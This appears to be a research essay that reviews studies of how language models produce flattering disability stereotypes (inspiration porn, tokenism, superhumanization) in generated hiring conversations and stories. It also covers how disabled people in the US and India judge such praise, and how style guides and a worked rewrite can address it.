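Adding a marginalized caste and gender (woman or transgender) to a disabled candidate's profile increased inspiration porn, tokenism and superhumanization by 10% to 51%. The other five labels were already so common that they could not rise much. The table gives changes relative to conversations about candidates whose profiles specified only a disability.

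| Added to disability | Inspiration porn | Tokenism | Superhumanization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized gender | +4% | +24% | +8% |
| Dalit caste | −3% | +42% | +20% |
| Both | +51% | +51% | +10% |

These are relative changes, so a 50% rise would take a label from 40% of conversations to 60%.

Phutane and colleagues conclude that harms compound when marginalized identities overlap, so that testing one identity at a time misses some harms. Their figures for inspiration porn support this well, since gender and caste each made little difference alone but together increased it by half. The evidence is weaker for the other two labels. Adding both identities raised tokenism by less than the sum of their separate effects, and raised superhumanization by less than adding caste alone did.

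The same pattern appears within some models. In DeepSeek's conversations, the three labels together were 8% less common with a marginalized gender and 17% less common with Dalit caste, but 38% more common with both. Auditors who tested gender and caste separately would have concluded that each slightly reduced the labelled harms.

A longer list of identities gives two managers more to talk about, which could explain some of these increases but not most of them. When the researchers tested disabled Brahmins and disabled men, adding those dominant identities increased the three labels by only 6%.

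GPT-4.1 often described disabled Dalit candidates in terms of hardship. One manager says that a candidate's "resilience translates into persistence and problem-solving skills". Another thinks a candidate's "experience and resilience" might make him a role model for students from marginalized backgrounds, and adds that the school might qualify for government incentives. The profiles included nothing about what the candidates had endured. The model inferred resilience from caste and disability, much as GPT-4 inferred that the woman at the mirror was strong from her race and gender. These examples are evidence of resilience narratives about Dalits too, although the audit doesn't count resilience separately from extraordinary talent.

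### A symbol and a risk

In many of the conversations, managers praise a candidate as a symbol while doubting them as a worker. In one conversation generated by GPT-4.1, a manager notes that the candidate, Kiran, is transgender and Dalit and has cerebral palsy. The manager calls the combination significant for diversity, then warns that "there could be resistance from parents".

The shares in the table imply that this is common. If 84% of GPT-4.1's conversations had tokenism and 78% had anticipated ableism, at least 62% must have had both. For DeepSeek, the minimum is 70%.

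The praise and the doubt are easy to combine because the praise is about what Kiran would represent to pupils and do for the school's reputation, while the doubt is about whether Kiran could do the job without upsetting anyone. Being a role model doesn't resolve the doubt, since a role model can still be a poor teacher. Kiran's five years in the classroom would address it much better, because a manager could point out that Kiran has already dealt with several hundred parents.

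This helps explain why disabled people may object to a conversation even when it ends in their favour. The managers might hire Kiran for the sake of diversity while still regarding Kiran as a risk. If the school later met its diversity target, it would have less reason to keep Kiran.

The prompt is partly responsible for the mixture. A model that has to write a long discussion between two managers will probably make one enthusiastic and the other sceptical, whoever the candidate is. Even if the format produces the disagreement, the model makes it about disability. With a non-disabled teacher, the sceptic would have to worry about something else, such as exam results.

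### Why toxicity classifiers found nothing

Phutane and colleagues ran the conversations through four toxicity classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Perspective API and the open-source program Detoxify. Scores were close to zero, and none passed 0.3, the researchers' threshold for flagging a text. A specialized model, built to find covert threats to people's identity and competence in conversations about caste and race, flagged some of the conversations, but far fewer than GPT-5-chat did.

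The classifiers were built to detect other kinds of harm. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) quote Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. A conversation in which two managers politely agree that a blind teacher would be an inspiration doesn't fit that definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The hiring conversations could run to several thousand characters. If they were submitted whole, Perspective scored little more than the opening remarks. The limit can't be the main reason the harms went undetected, because the other classifiers found nothing either.

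Perspective will close at the end of 2026, but it will continue to influence research. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used it to evaluate language models. A good Perspective result in one of those papers is not evidence that a model avoids flattering stereotypes.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often missed hate speech about disabled people. The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the classifiers' mistakes. Positive words such as "strong", "brave" and "respect" helped hateful sentences pass, although the researchers attributed only 4% to 9% of the missed cases they examined to such words. Inspiration narratives are full of these words, so a classifier misled by them is even less likely to flag those narratives.

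Making the classifiers stricter would probably do more harm than good. In one dataset in the same audit, Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of harmless sentences about some groups, with Jewish and disabled people the worst affected. A stricter filter could block a disabled person's post about a new wheelchair and still allow a tribute to that person's courage.

### A detector that anyone can run

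General-purpose models do better when told what to look for. GPT-5-chat worked as a labeller because it had definitions and, for most labels, five worked examples. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found that disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's comments on ableist language as much as with those of trained annotators from the disability community. This doesn't show whether disabled people in India would judge the hiring conversations as GPT-5-chat did.

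Because OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-5-chat, Phutane and colleagues also trained a small replacement by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, on GPT-5-chat's labels. This detector matched human labels for inspiration porn in 82% of one set of 100 conversations and in 90% of the 60 that the researchers had set aside.

The detector was less reliable for some other labels. On the 60 conversations, its accuracy was only 62% for technoableism and 60% for ability saviorism, because it flagged them far too often. About a third of the conversations it flagged for superhumanization were false alarms. The detector could help choose which of ten thousand conversations a person should read, but a company shouldn't reject a text based on its output alone. It was trained only on hiring dialogues about three disabilities, so someone would have to test it again before using it on biographies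 or stories.

### How much the labels cover

The baseline suggests that the labels are broad. Of the 60 conversations about a candidate with no specified identities, 26 had at least one label. Some of these labels were deserved, as when managers remarked that hiring someone without a disability would save money on accommodations, which is prejudiced even when no disabled person is present. But the line giving the candidate's disability as "none" invited the remark, and real job applications seldom include one.

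Counting every conversation with at least one of eight labels also produces a large total even when each label is uncommon. If eight unrelated labels each appeared in just 7% of conversations, 44% of the conversations would have at least one. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor summary of how bad the conversations are, and the shares for individual labels are more useful.

The labelling rules also raise the numbers, because a conversation gets the label even if one manager voices a stereotype and the other rejects it. For example, one manager could say that a blind teacher would inspire the children, and the other could reply that the school should hire her because her pupils learn geography. The audit counts this conversation the same as one in which both managers call her inspiring. Separate labels for endorsed and rejected stereotypes would show how often a stereotype goes unchallenged.

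Two of the labels also make it hard to discuss barriers. The researchers' example of ability saviorism is a manager who proposes to give a candidate "assistive technology and a dedicated assistant". The manager should have asked what the candidate needs instead of assuming. But disabled workers also request accessible software and human assistance, and employers in many countries have a duty to consider those requests. An audit should distinguish a presumptuous offer from a promise to remove a barrier, such as a broken lift, and these definitions make that difficult.

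Like the least detailed persona prompts, this one gave the managers little to discuss besides identity. If it had included a résumé, they could have discussed exam results or programming languages, and some of the inspirational language might have disappeared. The comparison with disabled Brahmins and disabled men shows that the models treat groups differently under the same prompt, but it doesn't show how they would treat a full application.

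There is no human comparison either. Real managers may say the same things in meetings, or worse. Having recruiters write or act out the same conversations, and labelling them in the same way, would show whether the models exaggerate what managers say or merely reproduce it, though neither result would excuse the harms in the generated text.

### From a conversation to a decision

Readers can't tell from a conversation full of praise whether the candidate would get the job. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' words match their decisions, looking at gender and race rather than disability. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity but not qualifications. Five models then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale for each version.

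The female versions got warmer descriptions, but the male versions' estimated salaries were 1% to 3% higher on average. The recommended jobs differed only slightly in how managerial they were. The warmth largely came from adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés, so it isn't good evidence that models flatter women unprompted. But the study shows that auditing one kind of output can't replace auditing another.

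Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included disability-related awards. This suggests that a model can penalize a disabled candidate whom it might also call inspiring, although nobody tested both in the same experiment. Hiring results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés and found that racial bias had reversed direction across model generations. If bias against disabled candidates changed in the same way, newer models might favour them, perhaps for the tokenistic reasons the managers gave.

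Phutane's prompt already asked for the candidate's probability of success, which would help to connect praise with hiring decisions. Researchers could compare this probability in conversations with and without inspiration porn, for candidates with the same disability and job. If the inspiring candidates got lower probabilities, the praise would be a consolation for being turned down. If they got higher ones, critics would have to explain why applicants should object to a stereotype that might get them hired.

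## How disabled people judge these portrayals

In the hiring audit, GPT-5-chat applied most of the labels. Other studies asked disabled people themselves what they think of generated stories, or of the kind of compliments found in them. Participants mostly disliked pity but disagreed a good deal about praise.

### Focus groups with a Google chatbot

For *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults, usually three at a time. The participants included 20 blind people, 19 people with limited mobility and 12 who were hard of hearing, and some had more than one of these disabilities. They talked with a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, then Google's dialogue model.

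The researchers wrote six opening prompts, each asking for a story about "a person with disabilities" completing a task, using assistive technology, spending time with friends, finding the way somewhere, doing a job or going on an adventure. Each group used three. A moderator typed the first prompt, and participants then asked the chatbot follow-up questions and steered the story. In a later survey, participants rated conversations from groups that had used the other three prompts.

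Participants recognized two forms of inspiration porn in the chatbot's answers. In one, disabled characters performed implausible, superhuman feats, which participants called infantilizing. In the other, characters received praise for everyday tasks or for just existing, and many were the best at their jobs for no stated reason. One participant compared these stories with news reports that marvel at someone for writing a book "while being blind".

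Another participant called inspiration porn "a double whammy" because it pressures disabled people to do extraordinary things and also uses them to motivate everyone else. But this participant added that daily tasks "are extraordinary anyways", which complicates the usual objection to praising disabled people for ordinary acts.

The chatbot also wrote many rescue stories. In one, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him across. In others, friends lift someone out of a wheelchair or repeatedly push a wheelchair user into water. A participant who uses a wheelchair said that people in grocery stores push his chair out of their way without asking. Some participants counted rescues as inspiration porn too. One defined inspiration porn as stories in which non-disabled people help disabled people achieve their dreams. This is broader than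 the usual definition because readers may admire the helper rather than the disabled person.

Many characters were sad and lonely until a magical being removed their disability. In one story, John, who has no legs and is tired of people laughing at him, becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. One participant connected such endings with the medical model of disability. Participants accepted sad stories that reflected realistic experiences and didn't make disability the cause of the tragedy, though many preferred happy ones.

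Some answers were wrong. When a group asked why a character called Tom was watching his friends play basketball instead of joining in, the chatbot replied that he couldn't play because he was in a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport.

### "I wouldn't say offensive"

Participants seldom called the answers offensive or toxic. They were more likely to call them simplistic, extreme or unconstructive, and one said an answer "broke my brain". Many had expected little of a chatbot and made allowances for it. If the researchers had asked only whether the answers were toxic, they would have missed most of these complaints.

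Participants suggested 33 other terms for rating the answers, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive", "relatable", "accurate" and "violation of autonomy". They wanted raters to use these alongside "toxic", which they still considered necessary. Gadiraju and colleagues condensed the suggestions into six questions for people who rate a model's output:

- Does it accurately represent people's lives?
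- Does it objectify disabled people, for example as inspiration?
- Does it ignore the details of a person's identity?
- Does it make assumptions?
- Does it violate someone's autonomy?
- Does it discourage people about their abilities?

Asking about autonomy would reveal the problem in the story of the girl who carries a man across the street, even though the story contains no insults or words such as "brave" or "inspiring".

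The study was designed to find out what kinds of harm disabled people notice, so it doesn't report how many of the stories contained inspiration porn. The moderator asked whether answers made assumptions or could seem offensive, which may have encouraged criticism. She was not disabled, and she did the first round of sorting participants' comments into themes.

### What newer models write

Google has long since replaced LaMDA, but Smith and colleagues later gave GPT-4o a very similar prompt, which allows a rough comparison. In GPT-4o's story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee, and nobody laughs at her, carries her or cures her. She finds the beans by the Braille labels on her jars and listens for the kettle, the kind of practical adaptation that participants had found missing from LaMDA's stories.

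But the story ends by calling Emily's routine "a testament to her independence and adaptability" and proof that determination and skill let her manage daily tasks. Emily is much more capable than the man at the kerb, but the narrator still admires her for making coffee. The cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected also suggest that newer models write less about helplessness and more about overcoming.

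Emily's story can't show how common such stories are. Smith and colleagues wanted ableist examples, so they kept generating stories until they had one that at least two of three disabled readers found ableist. GPT-4o may have written better stories that they discarded.

LaMDA also focused on visible disabilities. It mentioned wheelchairs more than anything else, and when one group asked about invisible disabilities, it wrote about a girl with no arms or legs. Newer models may still do this to a lesser degree. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how to make workplaces more welcoming. The models often discussed vision, hearing and mobility but rarely speech. GPT-4.1 did best, covering 64% of nine disability categories on average, but it was also one of the judges. Accessibility advice is very different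 from a story, so these results are only indirect evidence about how models portray disabled characters.

### Disagreement over the same story

Smith and colleagues divided 110 people into seven groups by disability to find out what disabled readers objected to. Each group read a GPT-4o story about a character with the group's disability. All participants had a university degree and some training in disability or diversity. They also read definitions of ableism that listed inspiration porn and excessive praise for basic tasks.

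Even so, they often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. Fleiss' kappa, a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.175 among people with reduced mobility to 0.396 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. In two of the seven groups, no majority thought the story as a whole was ableist, although the researchers had picked the stories for their ableism.

In one sentence, Emily "felt a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of coffee filled the room. A third of participants labelled it ableist, mentioning excessive praise and low expectations. The others may have read it as a description of ordinary enjoyment in making coffee.

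In a second study, 106 other disabled people reviewed corrections to these stories. Some thought the corrections removed too much. A participant in the deaf group said that deleting a mention of deafness made the portrayal less nuanced. One in the mental health group said that diluting the language was itself ableist because it "reduces the struggle". Another criticized the corrections by saying that disabled people are "a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for". Critics who object to every compliment can seem to think disabled people are too fragile to be complimented.

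Other participants became more critical of the stories. One in the autism group had seen nothing ableist at first but agreed with some of the objections after reading GPT-4o's notes. The study doesn't show whether the notes helped this participant notice a real problem or merely persuaded them there was one. Another participant said the exercise "defined language that always bothered me". People's judgments therefore depend partly on whether they already know the criticism.

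### Always happy

Wu and colleagues asked ten caregivers and specialists, such as speech-language pathologists, to try Persona-L, the Down syndrome persona system. Each created three personas, one each for family life, school and work, then talked to one of them.

Their main complaint about the tone was that the personas were always in a good mood. "Everything has an exclamation point," one said. "Everything is happy." The same participant said that everybody has bad days, and others noted the absence of frustration or struggle. They thought many of the facts were accurate, including the use of checklists and visual schedules, and one found a persona's enthusiasm for Taylor Swift realistic. But they thought the personas' sentences were far too long and polished.

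Persona-L includes a stereotype detector that checks one sentence at a time. A single cheerful sentence is not a problem, so this design is poorly suited to detecting text in which every sentence is cheerful.

None of the ten judges had Down syndrome. Wu and colleagues argue that caregivers can speak reliably for people who can't easily give feedback themselves, but some of the caregivers assumed quite limited abilities in their suggestions. One thought few people with Down syndrome could work as a waiter or customer service professional. Another said she never thought of her clients or her brother as good advocates for themselves.

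These may accurately describe the people the participants know. They could also be examples of the low expectations that disabled critics complain about, and a waiter with Down syndrome might well have disagreed with them. The participants objected to low expectations elsewhere. For example, the menu of ages stopped at 40 because the designers' data covered people aged 10 to 40, but participants thought the limit implied that people with Down syndrome die young.

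### Models as judges of ableist comments

Before leading the hiring audit, Mahika Phutane worked on *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), which tested whether models and disabled people agree about ableism. The study used 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones. The researchers found most of them by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people had called out ableist remarks, and took others from academic papers. Because people wrote the comments, the ratings are evidence of how disabled people and models judge praise, but not of how often models write it.

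In the United States, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. Four language models and three toxicity classifiers rated the same comments. The table gives the averages.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
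| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.34 | – | – |

The three toxicity classifiers gave by far the lowest scores. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. But the language models used the same scale as the human raters, and some of the largest differences between their ratings and those of disabled people were on compliments. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. A compliment on a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see" got 8.40 from disabled people and 2.60 from Gemini.

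The models did better when the researchers asked about ableism instead of toxicity. GPT-4, Claude and Llama then rated the ableist comments at least as harshly as disabled people did on average. The models seem to detect ableism without rating it as especially toxic, whereas disabled people gave similar scores for both. A company that uses a model as a judge should therefore ask about the specific problem it wants to detect.

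These high toxicity ratings seem to contradict the focus groups, where participants rarely called anything toxic. One likely reason for the difference is that the focus groups discussed a chatbot's stories about imaginary people, and participants expected little of chatbots. The rated comments, by contrast, were remarks someone might make directly to a disabled person. The researchers also used a broad definition of toxicity, much like Perspective's.

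Models can also be too strict. One of the harmless comments pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6. A moderation system that relied on this judgment might delete a complaint about ableism.

### Explanations that disabled people found cold

Phutane and colleagues then asked 40 other disabled people to assess the models' explanations of 25 comments. Participants appreciated that the models identified common forms of ableism, but found many explanations vague, clinical or judgmental. One objected to being told that a remark contributes to stigma but not how.

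GPT-4's explanation was that the comment "You shouldn't let your disability hold you back" ignores "systemic barriers and individual realities". A disabled participant compared the comment to telling wheelchair users that they could get up the stairs if they believed hard enough. Both explanations make much the same point, but someone who has never heard of ableism would understand the participant's more easily.

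Participants also thought the models misjudged people's intentions. Gemini described a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair as "extremely malicious", but one participant thought people who say such things probably don't realize that an injury or illness can make a wheelchair necessary for life. Llama sometimes described comments as only "potentially condescending" when participants thought they were plainly condescending.

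Smith's participants, by contrast, liked GPT-4o's notes on the stories. They agreed with these notes about as much as with a set based on disabled people's own comments, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's, 23% preferred the other set and 33% had no preference.

This doesn't mean that a model explains ableism better than a disabled person does. The second set combined many people's remarks, which the researchers had condensed with GPT-4o's help, and some participants found it wordy or inconsistent. They also believed that an AI had written both sets. GPT-4o's notes were clearer and more consistent and offered a correction for each problem, while the explanations in the earlier study were typically one or two sentences long.

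### Ratings in the United States and India

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) translated 100 of the comments into Hindi and compared ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India. The table shows the average ableism ratings for six of the English comments, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Comment | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.11 | 9.56 |
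| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 7.04 | 3.30 |
| Telling someone with ADHD not to be sad because they are "a superhero" | 6.89 | 2.40 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 5.78 | 2.8 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

On average, the Indian participants rated the ableist comments more harshly than the American participants did (6.97 versus 6.47). They were more lenient mainly about remarks they took as encouragement or concern. Many described the comments about positivity and ADHD as kind or motivating, while Americans called such remarks "controlling" or "ignorant".

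For the comment about a partner's love, the difference was reversed. American participants found it rude but thought anyone might hear it, disabled or not. Indian participants said it could make disabled people fear that their partners stayed with them out of pity.

The higher Indian average may partly reflect how participants used the scale, since Indians also rated the harmless comments as more ableist than Americans did (2.43 compared with 1.12). If they tended to choose higher numbers in general, their low ratings for praise are more surprising.

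Eight language models also rated the comments, including four American ones: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The American models' ratings of the charity comment averaged 6.18, in line with those of the American participants. Claude and GPT-4o labeled the comment "inspiration porn", while an Indian participant thought it might encourage other people to attend the charity.

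The Indian participants did share the critics' dislike of pity. They found "Aww, I feel so bad for your children" deeply patronizing. One compared disability to being left-handed, which people don't pity.

Some disabled people cited their resilience in response to pity and insults. One replied to the comment that disabled people are defective by writing that adapting to difficult circumstances makes them "more resilient than neurotypical people", who "couldn't even begin to navigate the world in our position". This resembles the superhumanization that auditors look for in generated text, but the writer was defending their own group against an insult and knew from experience what its members have to deal with.

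### Why the ratings differ

Phutane and Vashistha think culture explains much of the difference. Indian participants paid more attention to what the speaker meant and what relationship the two people might have. Reactions to the Hindi translations support this. Hindi has different forms of "you" for friends and for strangers. When a question about why someone didn't get better glasses used the casual form, participants imagined a concerned friend, but they found the formal version intrusive.

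However, American participants, such as the one who discussed the prayer about the wheelchair, also considered intentions. The countries therefore seem to differ only in degree.

Another explanation is that the Americans were more familiar with the criticism of inspiration porn. Stella Young's talk and similar arguments have circulated among English-speaking activists for years, but the Indians rarely mentioned the idea in their explanations. People who know the argument will probably notice the problem with "superhero" sooner, as some of Smith's participants did after reading the notes.

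Phutane and Vashistha seem to favour this view when they say Indian participants were "overlooking" the infantilizing tone of such praise. That wording treats the American interpretation as correct. One Indian participant wrote that life is harder for disabled people "because the world isn't tailored to us", but still sometimes wanted to "be commended for being 'positive'". This person understood the social model's main idea and liked the compliment anyway. The study doesn't report which participants already knew the criticism, so it can't show how much familiarity with it matters.

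The choice of comments probably contributed too. The researchers had collected them mostly from English-language posts in which disabled people complained about ableism, so the American participants were judging remarks that people in similar online communities had already condemned. Complaints by disabled people in India might have included more remarks like the one about a partner's love, which the Americans hardly considered ableist.

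The Indian sample was small, and the researchers recruited part of it through personal contacts and disability organizations. They report collecting three to five assessments per comment. Some comments must have had more, because an average of 1.63 requires at least eight whole-number ratings, but each row of the table could still depend on very few people. For example, the ratings for the ADHD comment might have been different if more of the raters had ADHD.

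Ratings of the four encouraging or concerned remarks in the table all differ in the same direction, so a single unusual rater is an unlikely explanation. But the remarks were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how large the difference is for praise in general. The study is good evidence that some disabled people in India welcome compliments that many disabled Americans dislike, but only weak evidence of how many do.

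### One standard or several

A company that used the American ratings as its standard might tell an Indian user that a compliment she enjoyed was ableist. If it used the Indian ratings, it would ignore remarks that many Americans find demeaning. Averaging the two would give the ADHD comment a rating of about 4.6, which might not reflect the views of many people in either country.

Disabled people within the same country also disagree, so separate standards for each country wouldn't solve the problem either. In Smith's study, people who shared a disability and had similar training often couldn't agree on which sentences in a short story were ableist.

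The models also adjusted poorly to a reader's country. Most models' ratings hardly changed when Phutane and Vashistha specified that the person reading the comment was in India. Two of the four Indian models, Nanda and Gajendra, gave the ableist comments almost the same average ableism rating as Indian participants did. But a model can match people's average rating and still differ from them on individual comments. Gajendra's output, for example, agreed with a comment that autism isn't a disability, a view Indian participants rejected.

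Changing the language had a much larger effect. GPT-4o rated the compliment on a blind person's fashion sense 7.67 for ableism in English but 2.67 in formal Hindi. Indian participants' ratings were similar in both languages, so the drop in GPT-4o's score doesn't reflect a cultural difference in their views.

The models also handled Hindi's levels of formality poorly. One comment, in casual and formal versions, advised disabled people to love themselves because love heals pain. Participants found the casual version encouraging and the formal one insensitive, but Llama labeled the casual version "a classic example of inspiration porn" and the formal one only mildly ableist. A detector that works on English compliments may therefore fail in another language, and a company would need disabled speakers of that language to test it.

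It makes sense to apply a stricter standard to words a model chooses itself than to words other people ask it to edit. Indian readers who like the word "superhero" lose very little if a model leaves it out of a profile of a student with ADHD. But a model that removes it from a mother's message to her son overrides someone who knows him and probably knows what he likes to hear.

Focus group participants suggested that a chatbot could ask users what kind of story they want, such as a positive or a dramatic one, and which disability it should be about. This would help a disabled person asking for a story about someone like herself, but not a blind employee whose manager asks for an inspiring profile of him, because the chatbot would be asking the manager.

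## How to judge a passage and write a better one

A manager who wants a profile of a blind employee could start with a journalism style guide. Journalists and charities have written rules for such texts for years, and some cover flattery as well as insults.

### What style guides advise

The Associated Press (AP) stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, had 35 entries related to disability in its 2022 edition (Poynter, 2022). AP tells writers to mention a disability only when it is clearly pertinent. In its examples, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison reprints, a story about a city's walkways can mention that a resident is blind and has a guide dog, but a sentence about a Philadelphia Phillies fan shouldn't mention the fan's paraplegia. AP also calls "inspiring" and "brave" clichés to avoid, according to Symmetry's *Writing about aging and disability*.

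Washington University in St. Louis suggests replacing "overcame his disability" with "was able to walk again". This is more precise, but it is only accurate for someone who can walk again. If a man who still uses a wheelchair has become a judge, the writer should just say that he has become a judge.

The National Center on Disability and Journalism's *Disability Language Style Guide*, last updated in 2021, gives a good example of the problem with "despite". When the physicist Stephen Hawking died in 2018, some media accounts described him as finally free of his wheelchair. Disability rights advocates replied that he had succeeded while using a wheelchair and a computerized voice, not despite them.

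The United Nations has the most direct rules on flattery. The *Disability-Inclusive Language Guidelines* (2021) from the United Nations Office at Geneva tell staff not to portray disabled people as inspirational or "superhuman", because this implies that it is unusual for them to succeed or be happy. They also call "brave" and "overcome" patronizing. The UN's *Disability-Inclusive Communications Guidelines* (2022) list "extraordinary/overachievers" as a stereotype, along with the beliefs that disabled people are incapable or dangerous. They ask writers to show disabled people in active roles and to be honest about barriers.

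The guides disagree about some basic terms. The Geneva office lists "disabled person" among terms to avoid, although many British activists prefer it. The National Center on Disability and Journalism used to recommend "person with a disability" as a default, but dropped that advice after many disabled people objected. Both guides tell writers to ask people how they want to be described, which is better than having a model "correct" an activist's own term.

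A list of banned words would also miss the GPT-4o story about Emily's coffee, which praised a blind woman's morning routine without calling her brave or inspiring. The University of Waterloo advises writers that a story involving disability need not be "a heroic narrative of overcoming". This advice works better because it applies to the plot as well as the vocabulary.

### Codes for writing about refugees and poverty

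Charity codes are less consistent about flattering portrayals. Bond (2024), a network of British aid organizations, has a one-page statement against "negative and racist stereotypes", a phrase that doesn't clearly cover portrayals of refugees as smiling and resilient. Its longer guide, *Putting the people in the pictures first* (2024), has a section on AI-generated images and content, which was new in 2024 according to Bond's *Updating our ethical storytelling guidelines* (2024). In its *Ethical Communications Guidelines* (2024), the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, promises to challenge stereotypes and include refugees in decisions about how to tell their stories.

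HIAS, a refugee aid organization, warns against the "perfect refugee" narrative in its *Guide to Ethical Storytelling*. Many refugees have no grand ambitions and just want to live safely with their families, and HIAS thinks telling only success stories stigmatizes them. This is close to Nayeri's objection. But the guide also tells writers to centre refugees' "strength, resilience, hopes, dreams, and achievements" to avoid sensationalizing trauma. A model that followed this instruction closely would produce something very like the "perfect refugee" narrative.

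VOICE, a network of European aid organizations, sees nothing wrong with celebrating refugees' excellence as long as such stories don't dominate. That rule is sensible for a charity's whole website, but an editor can't use it to decide whether to run any one story.

The journalists Heather Bryant and Denise-Marie Ordway, who both grew up poor, advise against three character types in stories about poverty: "the victim, the criminal or the exception" (Poynter, 2018). The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Reporting poverty*, a British guide written with people who have been poor, recommends combining a person's experience with statistics and an explanation of the system behind it. In one example, Mary Passeri and Sydnie Corley told the BBC how the low carer's allowance trapped them in poverty, and the BBC's report explained the policy and gave national figures.

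The foundation's guide allows uplifting stories. A contributor from a community group in north-east England writes that perfect coverage would include "overcoming challenges". People who live with a hardship sometimes want the kind of story that critics dislike, though he also wants coverage to look for solutions to poverty.

### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Neither the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec nor the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a rule specifically about flattering stereotypes.

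The Model Spec's section on fairness is more relevant to a friendly post about a blind colleague than its ban on hateful content about protected groups, because such a post isn't hateful. Under the fairness section, models should ignore irrelevant context and apply consistent principles to people of different backgrounds. A model that followed this strictly wouldn't call a blind accountant inspiring for work it would call competent in a sighted one. But a developer could easily assume the section covers only decisions, not compliments.

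Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, among other values, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. A thousand nearly identical biographies of inspiring blind people would be a good example of flattening, though applying the principle to them takes some interpretation.

Both documents discourage lecturing and moralizing, and Anthropic's also warns against condescension. These rules mainly protect the user. If a manager asks for a post about a blind accountant, the model shouldn't patronize the manager, but no equally explicit rule protects the accountant from a patronizing post. The companies could fix this by adding a sentence, preferably with an example, that tells models to respect the people they write about as much as the people they write for.

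### Five questions for a passage

The following questions combine the critics' objections with the most useful advice in the guides. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Would anyone write this sentence about a person outside the group? If a sighted accountant wouldn't be "inspiring" for doing the same work, the praise probably depends on low expectations.
2. Does it say what the person did? "Determined" and "resilient" could describe anyone, whereas an act can be checked.
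3. Who acts? The person may only smile and receive help, or may do everything alone while the people who could remove a barrier do nothing.
4. What caused the hardship? A few words of explanation are often enough.
5. Whom is the uplift for? Readers may learn something about the person, or may only feel better about their own lives.

A passage doesn't need a good answer to all five questions. For example, a report of a swimming race that mentions no hardship doesn't need to explain one. Asking whether anyone would write the sentence about an outsider works poorly for praise of Black women's strength. To judge that praise, a developer would have to answer the questions for several hundred passages and compare the results with those for other groups.

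### A promotion

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a post about a promotion, and supplies only the man's name, his new job and the fact that he is blind. The chatbot might produce something like this invented draft:

> Congratulations to Colin Baird, our new finance manager! Despite being blind, Colin has never let anything hold him back. His quiet determination and positive attitude have carried him over every obstacle, and he reminds the rest of us how little we have to complain about. We are lucky to have him.

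Only the first and last sentences would work if the accountant were sighted. The passage shows Colin's good attitude but none of his accounting work. It doesn't specify his obstacles, which could be anything from a bad commute to software he can't use. The uplift is explicitly for "the rest of us", who are meant to complain less.

Calling the draft ableist wouldn't tell the manager what to change. A useful harm statement identifies the clause, explains how it does harm, and specifies who is affected and how seriously:

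"Despite being blind, Colin has never let anything hold him back" presents blindness as the obstacle to his promotion, which makes the promotion sound surprising. The sentence mainly harms Colin, because the people he is about to manage learn nothing from it about his work. It may also harm blind applicants if managers come to expect less of them. One friendly post does little damage and is easy to correct. The harm would be greater if the firm wrote about all its disabled staff this way, or if the same language appeared in Colin's appraisal.

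The sentence about applicants says "may" because no experiment has tested the effect of such posts on hiring.

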